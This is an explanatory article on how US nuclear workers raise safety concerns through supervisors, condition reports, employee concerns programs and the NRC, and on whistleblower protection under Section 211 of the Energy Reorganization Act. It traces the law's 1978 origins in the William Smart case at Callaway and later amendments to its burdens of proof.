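# Employee concerns programs and safety-conscious work environments in the US nuclear industry

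## How a US nuclear plant worker can raise a safety concern

An employee concerns program (ECP) is an office at a nuclear company that receives and investigates workers' safety concerns, confidentially if the worker asks. It is separate from line management, the chain of command from a worker's first supervisor up to the site vice president. A safety-conscious work environment is a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the federal regulator without fear of retaliation. Workers in the US nuclear industry can take a concern to several places, and federal law forbids employers to punish them for doing so.

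Workers need more than one channel for raising safety concerns. In its 1996 policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observed that even in a generally good environment, some employees will not feel comfortable using the normal channels, and that their concerns may still be legitimate.

### The institutions

The NRC is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. In 2021 it regulated 93 commercial power reactors at 55 sites, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act*. The company that holds a plant's license, called the licensee, is responsible for the plant's safety, even when it hires contractors to do the work. These contractors range from firms that supply guards to manufacturers of special parts.

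Any worker can also raise a concern in person with the NRC's resident inspectors, typically two at each plant. Nilsen (2026) reported in the CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that NRC officials were proposing to cut the agency's annual inspection hours by 40%, but officials said the cut would not affect the resident inspectors.

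Under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates complaints from workers who believe that a nuclear employer retaliated against them. The department has no authority over how a reactor operates.

Section 211 also protects employees of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories and former weapons sites, where DOE, not the NRC, supervises the work. Except in the naval reactor program, these employees can complain to OSHA just as power plant workers do. DOE also runs a separate complaint program for contractor employees who have suffered retaliation, but OSHA warns that DOE will probably turn away a worker who has already taken the same complaint to another federal agency.

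### A missing weld record, inside the company

In a hypothetical case, a technician works for a contractor that is replacing a length of pipe at a nuclear plant. While putting the paperwork together, she finds no record of who made one of the welds, what procedure they used, or whether anyone inspected it. The weld may be good, but nobody can show that it is, and checking it will be slow and expensive once the insulation is back on.

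A US nuclear plant worker can report a safety concern to a supervisor, enter it in the plant's condition report system, or take it to the quality assurance group, an employee concerns program (ECP) or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A worker who is punished for speaking up can also go to the Department of Labor.

The technician would ordinarily tell her supervisor. He knows who is raising the concern, and he can act within the hour by sending someone to the records room or holding back the insulation crew. But he has authority only over his own people, and he works for the contractor, which might have to pay for redoing the weld. The NRC conceded in 1996 that pressure to reduce costs can make supervisors seem less receptive to concerns that are expensive to fix. The supervisor also decides what to tell the technician in response. If he dismisses her concern, some licensees have an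 open-door policy that lets her go to a higher manager.

Any worker may file a condition report, a short written record of something wrong at the plant. It goes into the corrective action program, where staff rank reports, assign them to someone and track them until the problem is resolved. A technician who reports a missing weld inspection record, for example, should assume that colleagues will see her name on the report. But once she files it, someone is responsible for the missing record and the company has to close the report. It might do so by finding the record, inspecting the weld again, or having an engineer argue in writing that the pipe is safe as it stands. The NRC expects licensees to give employees timely feedback on their concerns, but it set out that expectation in a policy statement that imposes no new requirements, so how much she hears will depend on the plant.

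She might instead go to the quality assurance group, whose staff check whether work met the requirements and whether the records prove it, so a missing weld record falls within their job. Some licensees let employees bring concerns to this group directly, which suits a worker who does not mind giving her name but would rather not have her own supervisor judge the question. The group can examine the rest of the contractor's weld records and press the responsible department for an answer. Like every other internal route, it gets its power from the company. The requirements these groups check against may change, since the NRC proposed in July 2026 to let licensees choose a new, internationally aligned quality assurance standard.

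The ECP is for workers who would rather not go to any of these people. Duke Energy's *Nuclear Safety Concerns*, a page for the licensee's workforce, first points employees and contingent workers to their managers, then offers the ECP as an independent and confidential alternative. Contractors can have ECPs too. BHI Energy's *Employee Concerns Program* lets any employee who supports the firm's nuclear business submit a concern, anonymously if they wish, and counts it as a concern "valid or not". So the technician may be able to choose between her employer's ECP and the licensee's. Either can look into the weld and take the result to senior managers, who decide what to do about it. An unsigned note protects her better but makes it difficult for ECP staff to report back to her. No NRC rule requires a licensee to have an ECP, and procedures differ between companies.

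### Taking it to the NRC

She does not have to try any of these first. In a brochure for workers, the NRC (2017) encourages them to go to their own management, which it says is best able to fix problems, but says they can come to the agency at any time. When she calls, staff will typically ask whether she has talked to her supervisor and the ECP, and why their response did not satisfy her. The NRC makes clear that she can report the weld without having the answers.

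The NRC calls a worker's safety concern an allegation, meaning an unverified assertion of impropriety or inadequacy in work the agency regulates. Under its directive *Management of Allegations* (2024), any NRC employee can receive an allegation in person, by telephone, by email or on paper, and there is no minimum level of seriousness. The employee should write it up and pass it within five days to a coordinator, who convenes a review board. The board normally meets within 30 days after the agency receives the allegation, judges how much each concern matters for safety, and assigns the follow-up. If the agency sees an overriding safety issue, it responds at once. Some office names in the directive may be out of date, because the NRC announced a reorganization in February 2026 that it hoped to carry out by the end of September, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing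 Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

For the weld, the board might send an inspector to check the records, or it might write to the licensee, describe the concern and ask for an evaluation. Writing to the licensee can surprise a worker who went to the government because she did not trust the company. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* explains that the agency does this because the licensee has the staff and documents on site and bears the primary responsibility for safety. The NRC tries to tell the worker beforehand so that she can object, and it leaves out her name. But it has to describe the weld, and if only three people ever handled those records, the licensee may be able to guess who raised the concern. Even when it asks the licensee for an evaluation, the NRC can still do its own inspection and take enforcement action if it finds a violation.

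A worker can report a safety concern to the NRC without giving a name, and the agency will carry out the same type of review. However, many NRC telephones display the caller's number, and staff may write it down. If the worker does give a name, staff must make all reasonable efforts to avoid disclosing it outside the agency, and inspection reports are to address the safety issue without indicating that anyone raised a concern. NRC staff are to explain that the name may still be disclosed because of a court order, the Freedom of Information Act, an overriding safety issue or an investigation of deliberate wrongdoing. A worker who will not talk on those terms may be able to get a written confidentiality agreement, which the agency can later revoke.

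A worker who gives her name normally gets a letter of acknowledgment and, at the end, a letter with the NRC's findings on each concern, in less detail if the subject is plant security. An anonymous caller gets no letters. She can call later to ask what has happened, but the NRC will ask for proof that she is the same person, such as a code phrase from the first call. NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* shows that in June 2026 the agency was still evaluating allegations from outside its own staff at about 40 reactor sites.

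### Complaining to the Labor Department

The missing record alone gives OSHA nothing to investigate. But if the contractor stops offering the technician overtime a week after she files her condition report, and she believes the report is the reason, she has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint. Under OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers*, she can file by telephone, by mail, online or at a local office, in any language. According to the NRC's guidance, however, the complaint must be in writing, so a written complaint meets both agencies' requirements.

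She cannot file a complaint with the Labor Department anonymously, because Section 211, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, requires the department to notify the employer, the NRC and DOE of every complaint. OSHA then investigates whether her report contributed to her loss of overtime and sends its findings to both sides. If it finds for her, it can order the contractor to make up her lost pay and cover her legal costs. If the contractor had fired her, OSHA could also order it to reinstate her. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, she can take the case to federal court.

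OSHA cannot order anybody to look for the weld record.

### Safety concern, retaliation complaint, chilled environment

The weld and the overtime are separate matters, though outside observers often confuse them. The weld is a concern about the plant, and the licensee must resolve it under the oversight of the NRC, or of DOE at a DOE site. That depends on whether the pipe is sound and the company can prove it.

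The technician's complaint about her overtime is a complaint of retaliation, which she can take to the Labor Department, the NRC or both. Only the Labor Department can get her the money, as NRC staff tell workers. But NRC rules prohibit retaliation, and the agency can take enforcement action against a licensee, contractor or subcontractor that breaks them, with penalties ranging from fines to loss of the license. She cannot stay anonymous if the NRC investigates, because it gives the employer the worker's name in retaliation cases. The NRC may first offer mediation, and if she and the contractor settle, it closes the complaint without investigating. Mediation does not pause the 180-day deadline for filing with the Labor Department.

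Congress separated the question of whether a hazard exists from the question of whether a worker suffered retaliation. Under Section 211, the NRC and DOE may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the worker who reported it has also filed a retaliation complaint. They also may not consider a finding of no retaliation when deciding whether the hazard exists. For example, a technician who reports a bad weld and then has her overtime cut may lose her retaliation case because the contractor had already reduced everyone's hours, but the weld may still be bad. A worker is also protected if she makes a reasonable mistake. If she reports a missing record that turns up the next morning in the wrong folder, the contractor still has no right to punish her for reporting it.

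In a chilled work environment, a whole group of workers has become less willing to report concerns. The rest of the crew may have seen what happened to the technician's overtime and stopped writing condition reports, but a chilled environment can also develop without anyone being punished. The NRC's examples include a procedure or supervisor that makes reporting a nuisance, and incentive policies that encourage fewer reports. The Labor Department decides individual workers' complaints and has no role here. The NRC does have a role, because its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2018) lists the freedom to raise concerns among the nine traits of a good safety culture. Any worker can tell the NRC about a suspected chilled environment, even if they haven't been punished. To evaluate the concern, NRC staff look at trends in allegations from the plant, reviews of the ECP, the licensee's own assessments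 and what inspectors notice on site. The agency admits that these cases are hard to evaluate, since the signs may be subtle and nobody may have openly discriminated against a worker.

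## The whistleblower cases behind the 1978 employee protection law

The technician who lost her overtime can complain to the Labor Department because Congress added an employee protection section to the Energy Reorganization Act in 1978. The addition was section 10 of *Public Law 95-601*, which authorized about $333 million for the NRC's 1979 fiscal year. President Carter signed the bill on November 6, 1978. The new section was numbered 210 until 1992, when Congress amended it and renumbered it 211.

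In the four years before the 1978 law, several people in the nuclear industry publicly clashed with their employers over safety. The case of William Smart, an ironworker in Missouri, is the most likely to have influenced the law, but the evidence for this is mostly its timing.

### An ironworker at Callaway

Smart worked for more than a year on the construction of the Callaway nuclear plant in Fulton, Missouri. His employer was Daniel Construction, the general contractor for Union Electric, which held the construction permits. In the fall of 1977 he found several faults in the work, which his lawyers later described in the *Brief of William Smart in Support of Exception to Initial Decision*. Some of the embedments, steel plates set in concrete walls to support other parts of the building, were defective. Reinforcing bars inside the walls were wrongly spaced, and the welders who made particular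 welds had not been properly identified.

Smart told his supervisors about the problems, and later the NRC, whose inspectors promised him anonymity and protection from retaliation. On December 13, 1977, NRC officials met with him at his home and asked him to go with them to the site that night and show them where the problems were. James Keppler, the director of the NRC's regional office, repeated the promise at that meeting. Daniel demoted Smart from general foreman to foreman the same month, and he then chose to go back to being an ordinary worker. On March 21, 1978, Daniel fired him, allegedly for failing to obey a foreman's order.

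Six days later the NRC sent Union Electric a notice of violations and an inspection report that confirmed much of what Smart had reported. On March 30, NRC investigators looking into his dismissal tried to examine Daniel's employment records and interview people who knew about it, but Daniel refused to let them.

The NRC responded on April 3 with its *Order to Show Cause Why Construction Permits Should Not Be Suspended* (1978), which threatened to stop work at Callaway until the companies allowed the investigation. According to Smart's lawyers, one purpose of the investigation was to find out whether the site had unsafe conditions that workers had kept to themselves because of "the chilling effect" of his firing. The NRC was already considering whether one worker's dismissal had silenced others, which is the idea behind a chilled work environment.

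### Whether a firing was the NRC's business

Union Electric argued that the NRC had no authority over labor matters, and that if it did, it would need a warrant. It also argued that the agency could protect the public without asking why Daniel had fired anyone, because it could inspect the construction as much as it liked and question any workers it suspected were afraid to talk.

The NRC's lawyers answered these arguments in Murray (1978), *Staff Brief Opposing Exceptions to Initial Decision*. James Murray, counsel for the agency's staff, doubted that workers would reveal much if an inspector asked whether they were afraid to speak up. In any case, he argued, the NRC mainly needed to know whether the company's conduct could have frightened a reasonable person into silence, because it might never become clear whether it had silenced anyone. He also argued that knowing the reason for the firing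 would help the agency decide whether to conduct a special inspection of the plant and whether to penalize the licensee.

A special inspection would have taken a lot of inspectors' time. By Murray's figures, the NRC planned to spend 45,000 inspector hours a year on site at the 92 reactors then under construction, or fewer than 500 hours for each. Inspectors could only check samples of the work. If Daniel had fired Smart only for disobeying his foreman, the NRC did not want to use its inspectors' time looking for defects that frightened workers might have hidden.

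A 1978 Supreme Court ruling that OSHA inspectors needed a warrant to search workplaces supported Union Electric's position, but the court had made an exception for closely regulated industries. Murray argued that no industry fitted the exception better than nuclear power, and that permit holders agreed to inspections when they accepted their permits.

The Licensing Board, the NRC panel that heard the case, ruled on September 28, 1978, that the agency could investigate and could suspend the permits until the companies cooperated. Union Electric and Smart appealed. The parties agreed to let work under the permits continue in the meantime.

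Smart appealed because the board had not decided whether the NRC could do anything for him if it found that Daniel had retaliated. His lawyers wanted a ruling that the agency could impose remedies, such as reinstatement with back pay, a fine or the loss of the permit. They pointed to a 1973 rule that already forbade licensees to punish workers who complained about their own radiation safety. They argued that if the government could protect those workers, it could also protect a construction worker who complained about public safety.

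The NRC staff disagreed. Murray had told the board at an August hearing, "We cannot take care of poor Mr. Smart," though he thought the agency could make rules under which a company would lose its license for firing an informant. Smart's lawyers said the NRC had broken its promise to him, and that other workers would hear about it.

Smart got his job back through a union grievance. On November 1, 1978, an arbitrator found that Daniel had fired him without justification. He returned to work on November 15 with an award of back pay, according to *William Smart's Notice of His Reinstatement*, which he submitted to the NRC's Appeal Board. He continued his appeal because the arbitrator could not decide what powers the NRC had. The Appeal Board decided the case in 1979. According to an index of decisions by the NRC, the board held, among other things, that the agency could use its authority case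 by case even without a regulation protecting construction whistleblowers. The NRC later adopted its own rule against retaliation, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* describes the two agencies' powers as complementary but independent.

### The reasons Congress gave

The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works published *Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizations* (1978), its report on the NRC bill, on May 15, 1978. The U.S. Department of Labor reprints the report's short passage on employee protection in its *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. The committee reasoned that employees and union officials could help ensure that employers obeyed the Atomic Energy Act, and that a worker who testified or gave information about a violation might suffer for it.

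Smart's lawyers explained the same theory in more detail, arguing that the NRC relied on companies to check their own construction work and on inspectors to sample it, so a worker who saw a mistake could serve as the inspectors' "eyes and ears". They also cited a September 1978 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors had found that NRC inspectors spent most of their time on site reviewing company records, and recommended that inspectors test more of the work themselves and seek out information from workers. They worried about how long it took to investigate workers' allegations but accepted that the investigations were necessary.

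An inspector reviewing the file may not notice that a weld record is missing or has the wrong name on it, but the crew that did the welding knows.

The committee addressed the objection that the law might encourage workers to make frivolous accusations. It thought this unlikely because a worker would have to pay the cost of the proceedings unless he proved the violation. This is a weak answer, because the cost would also discourage an honest worker who had little proof. To prevent abuse, the committee also excluded any employee who deliberately broke the safety requirements without direction from the employer. A welder who sabotaged a pipe could not use the law to keep his job, but one whose boss had ordered the bad weld could still be protected.

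The House version of the bill had no similar provision. The U.S. Congress' *House Conf. Rep. No. 95-1796* (1978) records in two sentences that House and Senate negotiators adopted the Senate provision.

### The cases attached to the law

Neither the Senate committee's explanation nor the negotiators' mentions any whistleblower by name. Several people now associated with nuclear whistleblowing in the 1970s are more famous than Smart. Karen Silkwood, a worker at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, had raised safety complaints with her union and federal officials before she died in a car crash in November 1974. Peter Faulkner, an engineer, lost his job after he took his criticisms of the industry to a Senate subcommittee. In 1976, three General Electric engineers and Robert Pollard, who worked on reactor licensing at the NRC, resigned in protest at the dangers of nuclear power.

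These episodes may have made Congress more receptive to protecting nuclear workers, but the law it passed would not have done much for most of the people involved. Section 210 gave a remedy to employees whose employers had fired them or treated them worse, and the General Electric engineers had left of their own accord. Pollard worked for the NRC, which the section did not mention when it listed licensees, license applicants, contractors and subcontractors as employers. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court cited Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee when it considered whether section 210 prevented a General Electric employee from suing under state law. That lawsuit concerned the reach of state injury law and is not evidence that Congress had Silkwood in mind in 1978.

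Faulkner's case is closer, since he lost his job after giving information to the government. But he gave it to a Senate subcommittee, and the section protected people who took part in proceedings, or other action, to carry out the nuclear statutes. It would have been arguable whether his statement qualified.

Smart's experience fits the law much better. He gave information to the NRC, his employer fired him, and the NRC's lawyers said they could not get his job back. The dates fit too, because the Senate subcommittee on nuclear regulation held its hearings on April 10 and 18 (U.S. Senate, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizations for fiscal year 1979*, 1978), just after the NRC had threatened to stop work at Callaway, and the full committee issued its report four weeks later.

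A remark by Senator Gary Hart, who managed the bill in the Senate, comes closer still. On September 18, 1978, while the Licensing Board was considering the Callaway case, Hart told the Senate that the new section was not meant to reduce the NRC's existing authority to investigate alleged discrimination and to fine a licensee or suspend or revoke its license. He added that the NRC did not have to wait for the Labor Department to finish a case. Union Electric was disputing that authority, and Murray quoted Hart in his brief against the company. But the quoted words do not mention Smart or Callaway, so Hart may have been making a general point.

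A simpler explanation for the section is that Congress had been adding this kind of protection to one statute after another, and could have extended it to nuclear workers without any particular case to prompt it. The Senate committee described the section as nearly the same as the employee protections in the Clean Air Act and the main federal statute on water pollution. Congress had modeled those protections on labor relations law and a 1969 law on the safety of coal miners. Smart's lawyers listed similar provisions in the laws on drinking water, solid waste and toxic substances.

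### The original section 210

The 1978 section prohibited employers from firing employees, or discriminating against them in pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment, for starting, testifying in, assisting or participating in a proceeding under the Atomic Energy Act or the Energy Reorganization Act. It also covered assisting or participating in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the law. Workers who were about to do one of these things, or had asked somebody else to do it, were protected too.

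A worker had 30 days after the retaliation to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor; the limit is now 180 days. For someone in Smart's position, the deadline would have passed on April 20, 1978, before the NRC's dispute with Union Electric reached the Licensing Board. The section did not cover Smart himself because Congress did not make it retroactive.

Congress also required the Secretary of Labor to notify the employer and the NRC of the complaint, finish an investigation within 30 days of receiving it, and issue an order within 90 days unless the parties settled. The department could not settle a case without the worker's consent, and it had to offer a public hearing before issuing an order.

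If the Secretary found a violation, the employer had to reinstate the worker with back pay and, if the worker asked, pay the reasonable costs of bringing the complaint, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. The Secretary could also order compensatory damages. Either side could ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days, but an employer could not delay complying just by appealing. If the employer ignored the order, the Secretary or the worker could sue in federal district court to enforce it.

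Murray expected the NRC to wait for the Labor Department's findings in most cases, but not when it needed to know sooner whether the company had retaliated, for instance because the safety of continued operations depended on the answer.

The section's weakest part was its list of protected acts, which did not expressly include telling a supervisor about a defect. Smart went to his supervisors before he went to the NRC, and if Daniel had fired him then, he might have had no case. The U.S. Court of Appeals (1984) read the section narrowly, ruling that an employer had not violated it by firing a quality control inspector over his filings. Congress changed the wording in 1992.

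On November 1, 1979, a year after he won his grievance, Smart called the NRC's regional office. *Discrimination Claimed by Mr. W. Smart*, an NRC notice written before the staff had checked his claim, records him as saying that a construction contractor at Callaway was denying him work because of discrimination. Section 210 was now in force, and he had 30 days to complain to the Labor Department. But the section protected "any employee" without specifying whether that included a man whom a contractor had refused to hire.

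## What Section 211 protects and what an employee must prove

The Labor Department has since heard complaints from rejected job applicants, so someone in Smart's position could now file one. Like anyone who complains under Section 211, he would have to prove that a covered employer knew or suspected he had done something the section protects, and treated him worse at least partly because of it. He would still get nothing if the employer could prove, to a high standard, that it would have treated him the same way regardless.

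### Covered employers

Congress has twice extended the 1978 list of covered employers. In 1992 it added companies licensed by states that regulate some nuclear materials under agreements with the NRC.

In September 1991 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed the case of a former Westinghouse Hanford employee who had reported safety violations at DOE's Hanford site. The judge dismissed it because the section did not then cover DOE's private contractors. Representative Wyden told the House in October 1992 that Congress was adding those contractors in response to the ruling, according to notes by the staff of the U.S. Department of Labor's judges. In 2005 Congress added the NRC, its contractors and DOE itself. The present wording would have covered the NRC as the employer of Robert Pollard, who resigned from the agency in 1976.

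### Protected activity

As enacted in 1978, the section protected people who took part in proceedings or other actions to carry out the nuclear statutes. In 1992 Congress extended protection to workers who tell their employer about an alleged violation of those statutes, refuse to do something the statutes make unlawful, or testify about them before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding.

The worker's concern must be specific and about nuclear safety. In FindLaw's *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), the appeals court agreed with Bechtel that general questions about safety are not protected. But it upheld the Labor Department's ruling for a Bechtel carpenter at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, who had repeatedly challenged the way his crew checked contaminated tools.

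Before 1992, courts disagreed about whether the section protected a worker who complained only inside the company. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against protection in Brown & Root v. Donovan (1984), the case of the quality control inspector fired over his filings. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, decided the opposite the same year in Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, and the Tenth Circuit agreed in Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock (1985), a case from the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas.

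The Fifth Circuit had the stronger argument on the wording. "Proceeding" suggests something a government body conducts, and the Senate committee's summary, in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act*, described workers who had "testified, given evidence, or brought suit". The practical argument favored the other courts. If the section protected only workers who had gone to the government, a company could fire an inspector for reporting a bad weld if he had not yet called the NRC, and workers would soon learn to call the NRC first.

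The Secretary of Labor sided with the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, and did so again in an April 1992 ruling that was then appealed to the Fifth Circuit. So for eight years, whether a worker was protected for reporting a defect to her supervisor could depend on which state the plant was in. Congress settled the question for nuclear workers that October by listing notice to the employer as a protected act. The department's staff noted that the question remained open under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act.

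An inspector who reports defects can be protected even though reporting them is his job. The Ninth Circuit protected Mackowiak, a quality control inspector, because inspectors carry out the NRC's requirements. Those requirements would mean little if a company could fire inspectors for being too thorough.

A similar argument could arise over staff who handle other people's concerns. Cary reports in *Hanford whistleblower lawsuit alleges time card fraud, other issues were buried* that Hayley Phillips, a former employee concerns coordinator at Hanford, is suing Bechtel National and two other companies, alleging that they fired her for discussing workers' complaints. The stated reasons for firing her were that she had breached confidentiality and misled investigators, and Bechtel says it does not tolerate retaliation. Some of the complaints were about time card fraud, which is much less closely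 related to the nuclear statutes than a bad weld is.

Section 211 covers reports of an "alleged violation", so a worker who is reasonably mistaken about a violation is still protected. Refusing to do the work is riskier than reporting it, because the law protects a refusal only if the practice is "made unlawful" by the nuclear statutes and the worker has pointed out the illegality to the employer. The Labor Department also held in the 1980s that a refusal loses protection once managers have investigated the hazard, found the work safe and adequately explained why.

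Section 211 has no clause about gathering evidence, but in 1995 the Secretary of Labor ruled for Allen Mosbaugh, whom Georgia Power had fired after discovering that he was secretly taping conversations at its Vogtle plant. The taping was legal in Georgia, and he had done it to support his safety complaints. Workers who break the law to get evidence, or take records unrelated to their safety concern, would have a much weaker case.

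A worker also does not have to follow the chain of command. Thomas Saporito, a technician at Turkey Point, refused to tell Florida Power & Light's managers about concerns he wanted to take to the NRC, and the company fired him. The Secretary of Labor ruled in 1994 that workers may go straight to the NRC, but Saporito eventually lost his case because the company had other grounds for firing him.

### What the employer knew and did

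The Labor Department asks whether the employer knew or suspected that the worker had made a report, because a manager cannot punish a worker for a report he knows nothing about. This can be hard to prove for workers who report anonymously. If a technician leaves an unsigned note about a weld and then loses her overtime, the contractor can say it did not know who wrote the note, and she would have to show that it at least suspected her.

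Adverse action means a change for the worse in a worker's pay or in the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Firing, demotion and lost overtime clearly qualify. A complaint about a manager's coldness or a dull assignment is harder to support, because the worker must show that it affected one of these.

### The two burdens of proof

Until 1992 the section did not specify how much each side had to prove. The Labor Department borrowed a test from Mt. Healthy v. Doyle, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher who lost his job after publicly criticizing a school policy. The employee had to show that protected activity was a "motivating factor" in the employer's decision. The employer could then win by proving by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have made the same decision anyway.

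Congress changed both parts of the test in workers' favor. The worker now has to show only that protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action, even if it was not the main reason or a large one. To escape an order, the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated the worker the same way if she had kept quiet. Lawyers usually take "clear and convincing" to mean that the claim is highly probable.

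Suppose a judge finds that the technician's condition report played some part in the contractor's decision to cut her overtime, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the contractor would have cut it anyway. The technician would win under current law, though she would have lost before 1992.

Explaining the change to the House, Representative Ford said that Congress also wanted to reduce frivolous claims. The Labor Department must therefore dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the worker makes a prima facie showing, meaning that her account, if true, would support the claim. It must also stop if the employer can already show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The department did not finish adding these amendments to its procedures until February 1998, when it published the rule in its *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Regulatory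 History* (1998).

In most of the United States, an employer may fire a worker for any reason that no law or contract forbids, and the laws that forbid particular reasons usually require more of the worker than Section 211 does. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their working conditions, the government's lawyer must show that the employer knew about the activity and was hostile toward it (known as "animus"). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) reaffirmed this test in September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Eases Path to Discipline Employees for Offensive Workplace Conduct*.

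| Law | What the worker's side must show | The employer's defense | Result if the defense succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211, since 1992 | Protected activity was a contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same | No relief |
| Section 210, before 1992 | Protected activity was a motivating factor | Preponderance of the evidence that it would have done the same | Employer wins |
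| Title VII (race, sex and similar discrimination), since 1991 | The forbidden reason was a motivating factor | It would have done the same | Violation stands, but no damages or reinstatement |
| National Labor Relations Act | Protected activity, knowledge and animus | It would have done the same | Employer wins, unless its reason was a pretext |

The U.S. Department of Labor's staff expected Section 211 to clear an employer completely if it proved that it would have fired the worker anyway. A later ruling in the department's case digest holds that a worker who proves that her protected activity was a contributing factor has proved a violation, and that the employer's defense only prevents the department from ordering relief. The worker gets no relief under either reading, but under the later ruling the employer has still violated the law.

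The Supreme Court considered similar wording in Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), a case under the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, said UBS had fired him for reporting pressure to slant his research. An appeals court threw out the jury verdict in his favor because the jury had not had to find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a worker must show that his report contributed to the firing but not that the employer intended to retaliate. Section 211 has the same two burdens, so the reasoning should help nuclear workers too.

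When Murray's case returned to the appeals court, the judges threw out the verdict again in February 2025, this time because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. They thought a report had to have actually contributed to the firing. Labor Department judges have often used similar language in nuclear cases, so employers may raise the same objection there.

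The employer's defense requires a judge to imagine what the company would have done if the worker had kept quiet. A member of the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals from the department's judges, made this point in Smith v. Duke Energy Carolinas (2015), a case summarized in the department's digest. He also thought that an employer's judgment that a worker was untrustworthy was inherently ambiguous evidence. A manager may distrust a worker because she lied or because she called the NRC.

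### A complaint from filing to federal court

Suppose the technician files her condition report on March 5, 2025. The contractor stops offering her overtime on March 12 and fires her on June 4. The 180 days run separately from each act, so she has until September 8 to complain about the overtime and until December 1 to complain about the firing. She files a complaint about both on June 16.

OSHA first decides whether her complaint passes the initial screening. It probably does, because she reported a problem to her employer under her own name and lost pay a week later. The law firm Zuckerman Law describes such close timing as a common source of indirect evidence. The contractor could try to stop the investigation by producing, for example, a memo from February that ended overtime for the whole crew, but that would explain only her lost overtime, not her firing.

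By law OSHA should finish investigating by July 16, and the department should issue an order by September 14, unless the parties settle. An NRC rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.71.9 Employee protection*, bars any settlement that would discourage a worker from giving safety information to the NRC or the employer. So the contractor can pay the technician to drop her complaint, but not to keep quiet about the weld.

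If either side objects to OSHA's findings within 30 days, an administrative law judge at the Labor Department hears the case from the beginning. Suppose the judge rules for the technician on June 3, 2026. She earned $40 an hour and usually worked ten hours of overtime a week at $60 an hour. Losing the overtime for the 12 weeks before she was fired cost her $600 a week, or $7,200. In the 52 weeks after she was fired, she would have earned $2,200 a week, or $114,400. The judge subtracts the $48,000 she made in another job, leaving $73,600 in back pay. If she had waited until October 2025 to file, she could not have recovered the $7,200.

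The contractor must now give her the job back and pay her the $73,600, even if it appeals. Any compensatory damages, such as those for distress, must wait for the department's final order. Congress added this rule in 1992 because of cases like Carolyn Larry's. A Labor Department judge decided the case of Larry, one of Ford's constituents, against Detroit Edison in October 1986, but the Secretary did not order relief until June 1991.

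The contractor can appeal the judge's decision to the Administrative Review Board, and then to a federal appeals court. The appeals court reviews whether substantial evidence supports the department's findings, without retrying the case. Bechtel raised the issue of substantial evidence in 1995.

On June 16, 2026, a year after the technician filed, the department still hasn't issued a final decision. Under an option Congress added in 2005, she can now take her case to a federal district court, as long as she didn't cause the delay in bad faith. She has little reason to, because the court would decide the case afresh and she would have to prove again what she already proved to the department's judge. The option might be much more attractive to a worker who was still waiting for a hearing or had lost before a judge there.

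Congress did not give employers the option of moving a case from the Department of Labor to federal court. Comcast tried to do so in a whistleblower case outside the nuclear industry, after the Supreme Court ruled in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury in some cases where a federal agency seeks money. A federal court in Virginia denied the request in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Comcast Bid to Move Whistleblower Case From DOL*, 2025). Only a few courts have considered the question so far, and other employers are likely to raise it.

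### State courts and the Energy Department

Workers can also sue under state law. Vera English, a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, complained to the company and the NRC about radioactive contamination that other workers had left. To prove her point, she left one contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean it, and she eventually lost her job. A Labor Department judge found that the company had retaliated, but the Secretary dismissed her complaint because she had missed the 30-day filing deadline.

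Vera English sued General Electric in federal court under North Carolina law, alleging that it had intentionally caused her emotional distress. The company argued that Congress had barred such state claims by creating the federal remedy. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in English v. General Electric (1990). The current text of Section 211, as reproduced by OSHA, expressly preserves workers' other rights under federal and state law.

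State law can give an employee a jury trial, and it sometimes covers complaints unrelated to nuclear safety. In October 2026 a New Jersey jury awarded $2.1 million to the former chief financial officer of Holtec International, a nuclear services company. *Ex-Holtec CFO Wins $2.1M Verdict On Whistleblower Claim* (Woolston, 2026) reports that Holtec fired him days after he objected to what he believed were false statements in a document for an investor. Section 211 probably would not have protected him, because his objection was not about nuclear safety.

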